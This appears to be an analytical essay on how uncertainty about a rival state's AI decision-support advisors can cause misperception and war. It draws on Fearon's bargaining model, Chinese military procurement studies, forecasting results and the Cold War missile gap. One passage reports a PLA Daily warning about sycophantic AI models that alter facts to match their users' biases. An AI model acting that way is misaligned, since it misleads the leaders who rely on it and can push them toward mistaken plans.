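# Uncertainty about a rival state's AI advisors as a source of misperception

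## AI advisors, misperception and the causes of war

An AI advisor is an AI system that informs or recommends decisions by political or military leaders but does not make them. The term covers software that reads intercepted messages and estimates whether a neighbour is about to attack, but not a missile battery that fires by itself. Armed forces already use a narrower version, called a decision-support system, which gathers and assesses information and suggests courses of action. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a typical use. An analyst asks for targets in an area, and the software draws on satellite images, intercepted communications and social media posts to produce a ranked list, with a confidence level for each entry. A human officer then formally authorises a strike or declines to. The US military now uses such systems in operations, including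 in Iran. *Coalition Operations*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes them as transforming how American forces operate.

AI advice bears on the causes of war when it concerns whether to fight, which is a much larger decision than choosing targets. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) described such advice as a future use of language models, which might summarise documents and predict an adversary's moves. However, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, wants it to move fast and sees no point in waiting for a risk-free version of the technology.

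In *AI and Expertise*, published under a pen name in the CIA's journal, Martin defines intelligence as leaders delegating their senses and sense-making to reduce uncertainty and gain a competitive advantage. An AI advisor extends that delegation. Reducing uncertainty and gaining an advantage can conflict, because both sides of a dispute could gain from less uncertainty, but a state usually hides whatever gives it an advantage.

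A good AI advisor would do four things for a state. It would judge the balance of strength, meaning who would probably win a war and with what losses. It would forecast the rival's moves, including the reply to any step that leaders are considering. It would detect bluffs, and it would find better plans for a campaign or a negotiation. The first three make a state's beliefs more accurate, whereas a better war plan changes the balance of strength itself by making the state more likely to win. Advisor quality means how much an AI advisor improves a state's decisions overall. It depends on the model, its data, its place in the organisation and whether leaders heed its advice.

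### Misperception

A misperception is a gap between what a state believes about another state and what is true. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) uses the word more broadly, to include miscalculated consequences. In *Misperception and the Causes of War*, Levy (1983) identified errors about the capabilities and intentions of adversaries and third states as the misperceptions most directly relevant to war.

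Before both world wars, states misjudged each other's capabilities and intentions. According to Jervis, every participant in 1914 expected a short war, and Germany expected Britain to stay neutral. Before the Second World War, few people thought a German offensive could defeat France, the British exaggerated the fragility of the German economy, and in the summer of 1939 Hitler doubted that Britain would fight. A good advisor could plausibly have caught some of these errors.

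It is harder to show that catching misperceptions would have kept the peace. Jervis points out that Britain and France would have fought much earlier if they had understood Hitler. States also go to war knowing the risks. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 although its army estimated only an even chance of winning, partly because its military position was getting worse. So even very good advisors could prevent only some wars by improving perception. Jervis also notes that only a war can reveal the true military balance, which makes it hard to say whose estimate was right in a crisis that ended peacefully.

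### Why rational states should prefer a settlement

Both sides lose something in a war, whoever wins. Two states that could foresee the result would do better to agree on it in advance and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this the standard way to pose the problem of why states go to war. In Fearon's illustration, two players divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of 100, less 20), and any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both.

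More generally, let the thing in dispute, such as a territory, have size 1. State A would win a war with probability *p*, and the winner takes everything. War costs A an amount *c*<sub>A</sub> and B an amount *c*<sub>B</sub>, both measured as shares of the prize. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. A prefers any share above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to war, and B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The bargaining range is the set of settlements between those two numbers, which both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so it exists whenever war is costly to either side.

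Fearon's argument rests on three assumptions, none of which he considers especially strong. It assumes that a true probability of victory exists, even if nobody knows it, that leaders are not risk-seeking about war, and that the states can either divide the prize finely or make up for an indivisible one with money or concessions elsewhere.

Fearon gives two main reasons why states sometimes fail to find a deal that must exist. The first is that they may not trust each other to keep a bargain, which is the root of preventive war (a war started now because a state expects to be weaker later). The second is that a state may have private information, something it knows about itself that its rival cannot observe, and a reason to misrepresent it.

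States' reason to misrepresent what they know matters a great deal, because without it they could simply share the information. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Berlin largely discounted the warning, and its secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Threats are easy to make, so a state that would fight and a state that would back down have every reason to say the same thing. A costly signal is an act that others believe because a state without the claimed quality or intention would lose too much by taking it. But as Fearon observes, such acts, like mobilising troops, can themselves raise the risk of war.

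### A worked example

Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6 and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to A, and B would concede up to 0.7 to avoid it. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives A a share between 0.5 and 0.7 to war.

Now suppose the two states disagree about A's chance of winning. A has counted B's ships and aircraft correctly, but it believes that B's leaders are badly advised and will use those forces poorly, so it puts its own chance at 0.8. B has more confidence in its own planning and puts A's chance at 0.5. A will accept no less than 0.7 (its estimate of 0.8 minus its cost of 0.1), and B will concede no more than 0.6 (its estimate of 0.5 plus its own cost of 0.1). No share satisfies both, although any settlement between 0.5 and 0.7 would still leave both better off than war.

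| Case | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| They disagree mildly | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 to 0.65 |
| A thinks B badly advised | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | None |
| A overrates B's advisors | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

In the table, a deal becomes impossible when A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than the sum of the two costs, here 0.2. Modest errors therefore do not prevent a deal. Even A's large error would not have prevented one alone, because if B had held the correct figure of 0.6, the two could still have agreed at exactly 0.7. B's smaller error ruled that out. The direction of the error also matters. A state that overrates its rival's advisors becomes more cautious and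 may concede more than it had to, but in this simple setting it does not make war more likely. That conclusion is less secure once states expect the balance between them to shift.

### The hope

Fearon lists three reasons why two states might disagree about who would win a war. Emotion may bias them, as when leaders come to believe their own rhetoric about the courage of their soldiers. The world is complicated, so analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions about a new weapon or tactic. Or each side may know things the other does not. Fearon considers only the last reason compatible with full rationality.

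AI advisors might help with each problem on that list. Their builders can try to give them no patriotic stake in the estimate. They can work through more of the complexity than a human staff can. They cannot read the rival's secrets, but they can infer more about them from evidence such as troop movements, procurement and past behaviour under pressure. If both states had such advisors, their estimates would move closer to the truth and so to each other. In the example, the advisors would not have to be very accurate. If each came within 0.1 of the true figure, their estimates would differ by at most 0.2, and some deal would still be acceptable to both states.

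Fearon shows that two states can agree completely about who would win and still fight, because one may not know how much the other minds the costs of war and may demand more than it will give. An AI advisor that could tell real resolve from bluffing would reduce that uncertainty too.

A 2023 CSET brief found that strategists in both the United States and China were drawn to AI for better and faster decisions, and described decision-makers as wanting AI to reduce their uncertainty about adversaries' intentions and capabilities. The brief also warned that relying on AI adds a new uncertainty about when the systems will fail and what will follow. White (2026) argues in *Untying the OODA Loop*, a US Army War College article, that predictive tools are open to deception and miss rare surprises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* adds that crisis bargaining often requires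 leaders to slow down and consider their opponents' perspective, and that AI's speed and lack of emotion may be weaknesses there.

### The objection

Those doubts are all about whether the advisors will be any good. The objection here applies even if they are. Suppose A and B both have excellent advisors. To estimate how a war would go, A still has to judge how well B would fight, which depends on how good B's advisors are. A cannot observe this because it is B's private information, so advisors who were supposed to remove misperception can become a new subject of it. In the example, A had no false beliefs about B's ships but was mistaken about B's advice.

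The Russo-Japanese War is a rough precedent from before computers. On the eve of the war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Fearon traces much of the disagreement to two things Japan knew and Russia did not. One was how well Japan's largely untested and recently reformed army could fight. The other was that Japan's far superior intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, which it had used to build an effective offensive strategy. Russia did not realise how well informed its opponent was, and it refused to make real concessions. This is only one war, and nobody can say how much of Russia's error came from underrating Japanese analysis and how much from underrating Japanese soldiers.

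Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which applies Fearon's framework to the race for very powerful systems, is the nearest published statement of the objection for AI. Delaney observes that a state can estimate a rival's data-centre capacity from satellite images and open sources, but will find it far harder to learn which algorithms run there and what they can do. Delaney argues that more uncertainty of this kind makes agreement harder and war more likely, although well-placed spies could supply decent knowledge. The essay is about AI capabilities in general. The difficulty should be greater with advisors, because A could know everything about the model and still not know whether B's leaders listen to it.

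*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, expects intelligence about how rival states use AI to become more valuable, including at the strategic level, which fits the objection. But it judges that the balance of AI capabilities is unlikely to affect the perceived risk of escalation. If that is right, errors about a rival's AI may be common and still not matter much. Their effect depends largely on how far the quality of advisors changes the odds of winning a war. If the best advice improved those odds by only two or three percentage points, A could be completely wrong about B's advisors and the bargaining range would barely change.

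The state that owns the AI advisors may not know how effective they are either. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that the perceived and actual effectiveness of a technology often differ over its life cycle. Fearon's private information is something a state knows about itself, but a state that has never used its AI advisors in a major crisis may have only a slightly better idea than its rival of how well they work. In the example, B's figure of 0.5 could come from misplaced confidence in its own systems.

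### Doubt about facts and doubt about knowledge

Uncertainty about a rival's AI advisors is both first-order and second-order, whereas uncertainty about its missiles is only first-order. First-order uncertainty is doubt about facts such as strength, costs or resolve, as when state A wonders how many missiles state B has. Second-order uncertainty is doubt about what the other side knows or believes about those facts, as when A wonders whether B understands what A's missiles can do. Because B's advisors affect how much B knows as well as how well it would fight, A's opinion of them changes what A can learn when B refuses a demand. If A respects B's advisors, the refusal is a reason to reconsider its own estimate. If A thinks they are poor, it can assume that B has misread the situation and has no reason to revise anything.

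The opposite condition is common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose students have each heard privately that the instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows, until one student says it aloud and makes it common knowledge. Two rival states could be in the same position as the students before anyone speaks, if each has an advisor that correctly puts A's chance at 0.6 but doesn't know that the other's advisor agrees. Announcing their estimates would do little to help the states, because each would announce whatever figure got it the better deal.

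## What a state can observe of its rival's AI advisors

To judge a rival's AI advisors, a state has to estimate how good the model is, what secret data it works on, where it sits in the organisation, and whether leaders heed it. A weakness in any one of these can cancel out strengths in the rest. An excellent model is of little use if the government never gives it access to intercepted messages, or if generals ignore its forecasts. Outsiders can see a good deal of the model, much less of the data and the organisation, and almost nothing of how leaders respond to the advice.

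### The model

Training a strong model takes large data centres, which satellites can photograph, and thousands of advanced chips, whose sale leaves records. Armed forces' own chip purchases sometimes come to light too. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes a Chinese military laboratory that asked in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100 processors for research using models from Alibaba and from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. But hardware is only a rough guide to what a rival's models can do, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to do more with less advanced chips. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that Chinese military researchers credit DeepSeek with getting advanced reasoning out of such chips.

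Public releases are more informative, because the rival can try them. Leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, notes that the US standards agency has identified a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. American companies keep the weights of their best models private but sell access to them. Chinese military researchers have used this access to train defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as Baptista (2026) shows in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, drawing on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Each side can therefore examine the other's public models directly,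 though Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

Unreleased models are a hidden capability. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). In December the two companies said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. A foreign government without spies in the companies learned of this ability only because the companies chose to announce it, after telling Washington. A government that kept such a model for its own planners would have no reason to announce anything. Estimates of the gap between American and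 Chinese models rest mainly on public releases, so they would miss such a model.

China may have hidden capabilities of the same kind. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news agency's summary of the House report, describes several visits to Zhipu's Beijing headquarters by people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit, the latest in August. The committees concluded with "moderate confidence" that the unit has a line of contact with the company, but they did not report what the visitors discussed. So an outsider cannot tell whether the unit gets anything better than the models Zhipu publishes.

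### The secret data

A state's advisor would differ from a commercial chatbot in working on secret material, such as intercepted messages, agents' reports and the state's own war plans. Outsiders sometimes learn what a state hopes to build. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes a patent application that a state-owned Chinese defence institute filed in December 2024, proposing to train a military language model on every main type of intelligence, from open sources to human spies and intercepted signals. Outsiders cannot tell whether any agency handed over its files. They have some reason to doubt it, because researchers at China's Academy of Military Science had warned in November 2023 that they had too little suitable material for training models in their own field of intelligence, and that using state secrets for it was difficult.

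Open-weight models make the use of secret data harder to observe. A Chinese military notice from May 2026, which IANS describes, required four families of commercial models to run on an internal network with no internet access. On such a network, the army can give a model secret files, and no outsider, including the company that made the model, sees the army's questions. The rival can download the same weights, but it would have to test the model without those files.

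The files may also make the advice worse. Haver warns that analysis could become less objective if the army uses models built to conform with Communist Party ideology or trained on biased reports. A foreign tester could look for such a slant in a public model but not in the army's own version of it.

A state with a full inventory of its rival's files would still have to guess their value, because that depends on how much the files reveal about the state itself, and governments rarely know how many of their secrets a rival has stolen. In 1904, Russia misjudged how many of its secrets Japan had stolen.

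### Chinese requests for decision-support systems

Public tenders provide much of the evidence about where AI advisors might fit into the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studies more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (invitations to bid for a contract) that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers selected them from a larger set using keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset themselves.

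Some of the requests were for systems that would advise on strategy. One was for software that would display major international and domestic events as they developed and help analyze the situation. Another was for "trend prediction for certain types of events", and at least one was for a system to help commanders plan a response to major events. Many others were for narrower tasks, such as finding submarines or tracking ships. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA has a particular motive for buying decision-support systems, because it distrusts its own officers' decision-making and hopes that software will compensate.

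Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests experiments more than a finished programme. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which proposals had produced working systems that the army adopted, and they had no information on how well any systems performed.

The sample is also skewed. The PLA published these requests largely to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry, and the collection contains no classified documents. It therefore shows the part of the effort for which the army needed newcomers, and the army's best AI advisors could be elsewhere. The requests about targeting in space were shorter and vaguer than the others, possibly because the army wrote less about what it considered more sensitive. The originals are no longer online, and the researchers left out references to individual documents, so anyone who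 wants to check their reading has to ask them for the sources.

### DeepSeek in the Chinese military

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the first Chinese military procurement document to name the company appeared in February. By late May Haver had found over 150 references to it in the procurement records of the PLA and the Chinese defence industry, although this figure counts some documents more than once. Cheung and Lau found dozens of separate documents over about six months in 2025. These documents show that interest spread quickly, although they are a tiny fraction of the notices on a procurement platform that posts around 25,000 a day.

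It is less clear that this interest has produced advisors for senior leaders. According to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek system in August 2025 for what was mostly staff work: translation, answering questions, writing documents and analysing flight paths. Haver identified only three likely cases of the PLA or the defence industry buying, or trying to buy, generative AI for intelligence purposes. These systems were for analysing internet data, early warning of infectious disease, and tracking science and technology, not for advising anyone on whether to fight. Another fifteen projects were plausible cases, some of them meant to support decision-making, but the documents were too vague to confirm them.

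The notices from 2026 relate more closely to command. IANS reports that in January the military sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" on which developers could work with both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

Products are no easier to interpret than tenders. Chinese officials promoted the P60, a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco, as an early showcase of DeepSeek's military use. Reuters (2025) reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish whether all the products described in them existed. Haver points out that companies selling such tools have a reason to exaggerate how well the tools work.

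| Source | Documents | Period | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI-related requests | January 2023 to December 2024 | Adoption and performance |
| Haver | Over 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records | February to late May 2025 | Whether the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence |
| Cheung and Lau | Dozens of procurement documents naming DeepSeek | About six months to October 2025 | Whether its claimed benefits survive military testing |
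| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related procurement documents | About three years to April 2026 | The overall extent of adoption |
| IANS, on the House report | Selected procurement notices | October 2024 to July 2026 | Any live operation using DeepSeek |

These studies overlap, so adding up their findings would exaggerate the evidence. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice for a cyber training range where DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House report quotes the same two phrases from a notice dated 10 July. The two notices may well belong to a single project.

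### The organisation and its leaders

An AI advisor's place in the organisation determines who sees its advice, how soon, and who can alter it on the way. A tender for a command system suggests that a headquarters will use it, but an outsider cannot tell from the tender whether the system's estimates reach the commander or stop with a staff officer. The tender is even weaker evidence of whether a leader would act on an unwelcome estimate.

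Official writing offers some clues about China. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper. The number stating that a human commander has the final say in operations using AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of that increase reflects the newspaper's greater coverage of AI, which grew from 967 articles to 2,513 over the same years. As Lim notes, *PLA Daily* publishes nothing without official authorisation, so the articles show the position the institution has committed itself to, not what its officers privately believe.

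Practice may be moving away from that position. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of the vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces, and of its chief of joint staff. Five of the six members whom Xi Jinping appointed to the commission in 2022 are now gone. Lim attributes both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI to Xi's distrust of his commanders. If Lim is right, Xi might rely on AI advice more than the newspaper suggests. But a leader who distrusts his officers could equally distrust the software they operate, so a foreign analyst could defend either conclusion with the same facts.

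Leaders may also heed an advisor because it agrees with them. Liu (2026) reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that *PLA Daily* carried a call in June 2026 for action against AI models that alter facts to match their users' biases. A leader might consult such a model constantly and become more confident in a mistaken plan. A rival that learned only how often the leader consulted the model would then overrate its advice.

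Beijing has more public information about American use. Some of the decision-support systems that the US military uses in operations, such as the Maven Smart System, are well known by name, and lawsuits have added detail. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government had refused any restrictions. According to Haver, Chinese military researchers follow American practice and have published on it. But public sources contain much more about which systems the Americans use than about how good the advice is, and they do not show whether an AI estimate has ever changed a president's mind about a crisis.

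### Why benchmarks are weak evidence of strategic judgement

A state that obtained a copy of its rival's advisor would still need a good test of strategic judgement, and such tests hardly exist. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers, and it works best when someone can check those answers, as with a mathematical proof or a computer program that either runs or fails. Nobody can check a recommendation to reinforce a border garrison in this way, because the opponent reacts to the move and nobody finds out what would have happened without it.

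Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a state that judges its rival's advisors by their results in mathematics or programming will probably overrate them. Its estimate would be more accurate for the verifiable parts of military planning, such as moving supplies or calculating the range of a missile, and least accurate for questions like whether the other side is bluffing.

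One of the few tests of open-ended judgement comes from AI research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in thirty, so even this result is only modest evidence of skill. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models at the time, scored below it. Choosing between research proposals is very different from choosing between war plans, and the experts' labels are opinions. Still, the results show that a model can be outstanding on verifiable problems and no better than chance at picking the more promising plan.

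### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasts are easier to grade than plans because events eventually show whether they were right, and AI has improved quickly at forecasting. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots, with a team of ten professionals. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' score as −20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap is far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot.

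Other results are consistent with this. In September, the Hindustan Times reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) writes that the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on its benchmark. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued only a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

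The tournament results give some support to the hope that AI advisors could predict a rival's moves. Because the results are public, each government also has reason to expect competent forecasts on the other side. But the results do not establish how good a particular state's advisors are. The tournaments cover a wide variety of events, not only international crises, and organisers can score the answers within months. Leaders more often need conditional forecasts, such as what the rival will do *if* they mobilise. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the field's remaining challenges. They are hard to score because a forecast about mobilising is never tested if the leaders decide against it.

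A rival also can't judge the quality of an army's forecaster just from knowing which model it uses, because the quality depends partly on how well the army has built the system around the model. The best forecasters are usually specialised systems that add software to a model, and Alexander estimates that general-purpose models trail them by about six months. The differences between bots can be large. Wilson's team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the top ten.

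### Why even the owner struggles to grade its advisor

A state can see its own AI advisor's model, data and advice, but may still be unable to tell how good the advice is. Suppose the advisor answers yes-or-no questions such as "will they attack this month?", and the state wants to know whether it is right 70% of the time or only 60%, which a good human staff might manage. Over 20 questions, the better advisor would get 14 right on average and the worse one 12. But the worse advisor would get 14 or more right a quarter of the time by luck.

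The number of questions needed follows from a standard formula. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the accuracy the owner wants to rule out, here 0.6, and *p*<sub>1</sub> the advisor's true accuracy, here 0.7. The usual standards are a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which put the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the formula:

*n* = [1.96 √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.84 √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)²

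The owner would need about 180 independent calls. An advisor that was right 60% of the time would get about 108 of them right, and the owner could rule out that accuracy if the score reached about 121. This assumes the owner already knows the 60% figure. Comparing two advisors on separate sets of questions would take about 360 calls for each.

| Advisor's true accuracy | Calls needed to rule out 60% | Time needed at two calls a year |
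|---|---|---|
| 65% | About 740 | 370 years |
| 70% | About 180 | 90 years |
| 80% | About 42 | 21 years |
| 90% | About 17 | 8 to 9 years |

Two grave decisions a year is a generous assumption for most states. An advisor makes many judgements during a single crisis, but they are not independent, because one mistaken belief about the opponent can make all of them wrong. Outcomes can also be ambiguous. If the advisor warns of an attack, the state mobilises and no attack comes, the warning may have been false or the mobilisation may have deterred the attack.

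The table also shows that an owner would notice an outstanding or terrible advisor fairly soon. It could do so faster by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, since probabilities give more information per question, or by testing the advisor on hundreds of ordinary events, as the tournaments do. Replaying old crises is less useful because the model's training data probably includes how they ended. The main weakness of such testing is that skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to a confrontation with an opponent who is trying to deceive, and there are too few confrontations to find out.

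A rival's difficulty in assessing its own AI advisor limits what spies can learn about it. A figure in a stolen internal assessment might rest on only a few dozen exercises. According to Cheung and Lau, Chinese defence researchers have already run into this problem with DeepSeek's models, and note in their evaluations that testing on small samples undermines statistical confidence in the results.

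## Why estimates of a hidden capability run too high or too low

Analysts who cannot observe a rival's AI advisors still have to tell their own leaders how good those advisors are. Whether they overrate or underrate the rival is partly predictable, because their organisations punish one mistake more than the other, and rivals boast about some capabilities and hide others. Three cases from the last century show how far such pressures can move an estimate: the missile gap, the American scare over Soviet computing, and Germany's trust in its Enigma cipher machine.

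### How fear of missing a threat inflates an estimate

A government that misses a real threat may lose a war, but preparing for an imaginary one mostly wastes money. Analysts know this, and they know that underestimating a rival is more likely to end their careers than overestimating it. They therefore have a reason to report that a rival is stronger than they believe.

Suppose an analyst has to report how many months ahead a rival's AI advisors are. The analyst's best guess is that the two sides are level, with uncertainty that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6 months. This means the analyst sees about a two-in-three chance that neither side is more than 6 months ahead. Suppose also that each month of underestimation is four times as bad for the analyst as each month of overestimation.

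Now let the analyst consider raising the reported lead, *r*, slightly. If the true lead is larger than *r*, the change saves 4 units of cost for every month added. If the true lead is smaller, the change costs 1 unit. Let *F*(*r*) be the probability, in the analyst's own opinion, that the true lead is smaller than *r*. Raising the report pays as long as

4 × (1 − *F*(*r*)) > *F*(*r*)

and stops paying when *F*(*r*) reaches 4/5. The best report is therefore the 80th percentile of the analyst's belief, a figure that the analyst thinks has an 80% chance of being too high. On a bell curve, the 80th percentile lies 0.84 standard deviations above the middle. With a standard deviation of 6 months, the analyst reports that the rival leads by 5 months. With 12 months, the reported lead is 10.

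In both cases the analyst believes the two sides are level, and only the uncertainty differs. Poor verification therefore inflates the estimate even when nobody has learned anything new about the rival. More generally, if each month of underestimation does harm *u* and each month of overestimation does harm *o*, the best estimate to report is the *u*/(*u* + *o*) quantile of the analyst's distribution.

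| Cost of underestimating, relative to overestimating | Percentile reported | Report if the spread is 6 months | Report if the spread is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 20th | Rival 5 months behind | Rival 10 months behind |
| The same | 50th | Level | Level |
| Twice as much | 67th | Rival 3 months ahead | Rival 5 months ahead |
| Four times as much | 80th | Rival 5 months ahead | Rival 10 months ahead |
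| Nine times as much | 90th | Rival 8 months ahead | Rival 15 months ahead |

The four-to-one ratio is only an illustration, and real analysts do not calculate it. But the incentive is substantial. With a spread of 6 months, reporting a 5-month lead reduces the analyst's expected penalty by about 30% compared with reporting what the analyst thinks most likely.

Leaders who know that a padded figure is an 80th percentile can plan with it sensibly, much as an engineer designs a bridge for more traffic than anyone expects. The figure becomes a misperception when they take it for the most likely one, and they may then add a margin of their own. A leader who treats the reported 5 months as the best guess, assumes the same spread, and has the same fear of being caught out will prepare for a 10-month lead.

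### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched the Sputnik satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints a history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, that compares the official forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets had.

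| Date | Forecast made in February 1960 | Air Force's own forecast, February 1960 | Forecast made in June 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 50 to 100 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 100 to 200 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 150 to 300 | 91 |

The 1960 forecast for the following year was at least 35 times too high. For mid-1963 it was four or five times too high.

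Washington punished low estimates more than high ones. In January 1960 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, presented the new forecast to two Senate committees. It was less alarming than earlier ones because analysts had begun to consider what the Soviets intended to build as well as what they could build. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, demanded to know why the method had changed, and a lawyer for the senators cross-examined Dulles until early evening. Dulles was criticized for being too relaxed, even though the forecast was still far too high.

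Budgets also influenced the estimates. In August 1960 the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The Air Force ran the American bombers and most of the long-range missiles, and a large Soviet force was its best argument for more of them. The Army and Navy were competing for the same money, so they had good reason to estimate low. These interests explain the order of the three services' estimates quite well, but not why even the Army and Navy predicted more than twice the true figure of 91.

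Much of that shared error came from a false assumption about the first Soviet missile, the SS-6. The Soviets kept testing it, so American analysts expected them to deploy it widely. But it was unwieldy, its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and the Soviets installed only a handful while they developed better missiles. Playing safe can explain why analysts report more than they believe, but it cannot explain this mistake, because what the analysts believed was wrong.

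Worst-case thinking also shaped those beliefs. In a chapter that Bird and Bird also reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces an early forecast of 500 Soviet missiles back to a forecast of 500 Soviet bombers. American planners had based the bomber forecast on roughly how many the Soviets would need to attack the United States effectively, assuming they wanted that ability, rather than on evidence from the Soviet Union. CIA economists then noticed from the numbers on the bombers' tails that the factory was making them in batches of five, not ten. This discredited the bomber forecast, but the figure of 500 was reused for missiles.

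The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of intercontinental missiles. A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact.

The claim that the Soviet Union had a large missile force was hard to disprove, because analysts would have had to show that there were no missiles anywhere in a very large country. In 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. An analyst at the National Security Agency recalled in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that this finding contradicted the official estimate, and that there was very little hard information of any kind. The Air Force replied that American spy planes had not flown over the right places. CIA analysts thought that a programme of the feared size would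 have needed up to 500,000 construction workers and that somebody should have noticed them, but this did not settle the argument.

Satellite photographs and a spy corrected the American overestimate of Soviet missiles. The first fully successful reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. An overestimate of a rival's AI advisors could last much longer, because satellite photographs cannot show whether a leader is taking good advice.

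### The Soviet cybernetics scare

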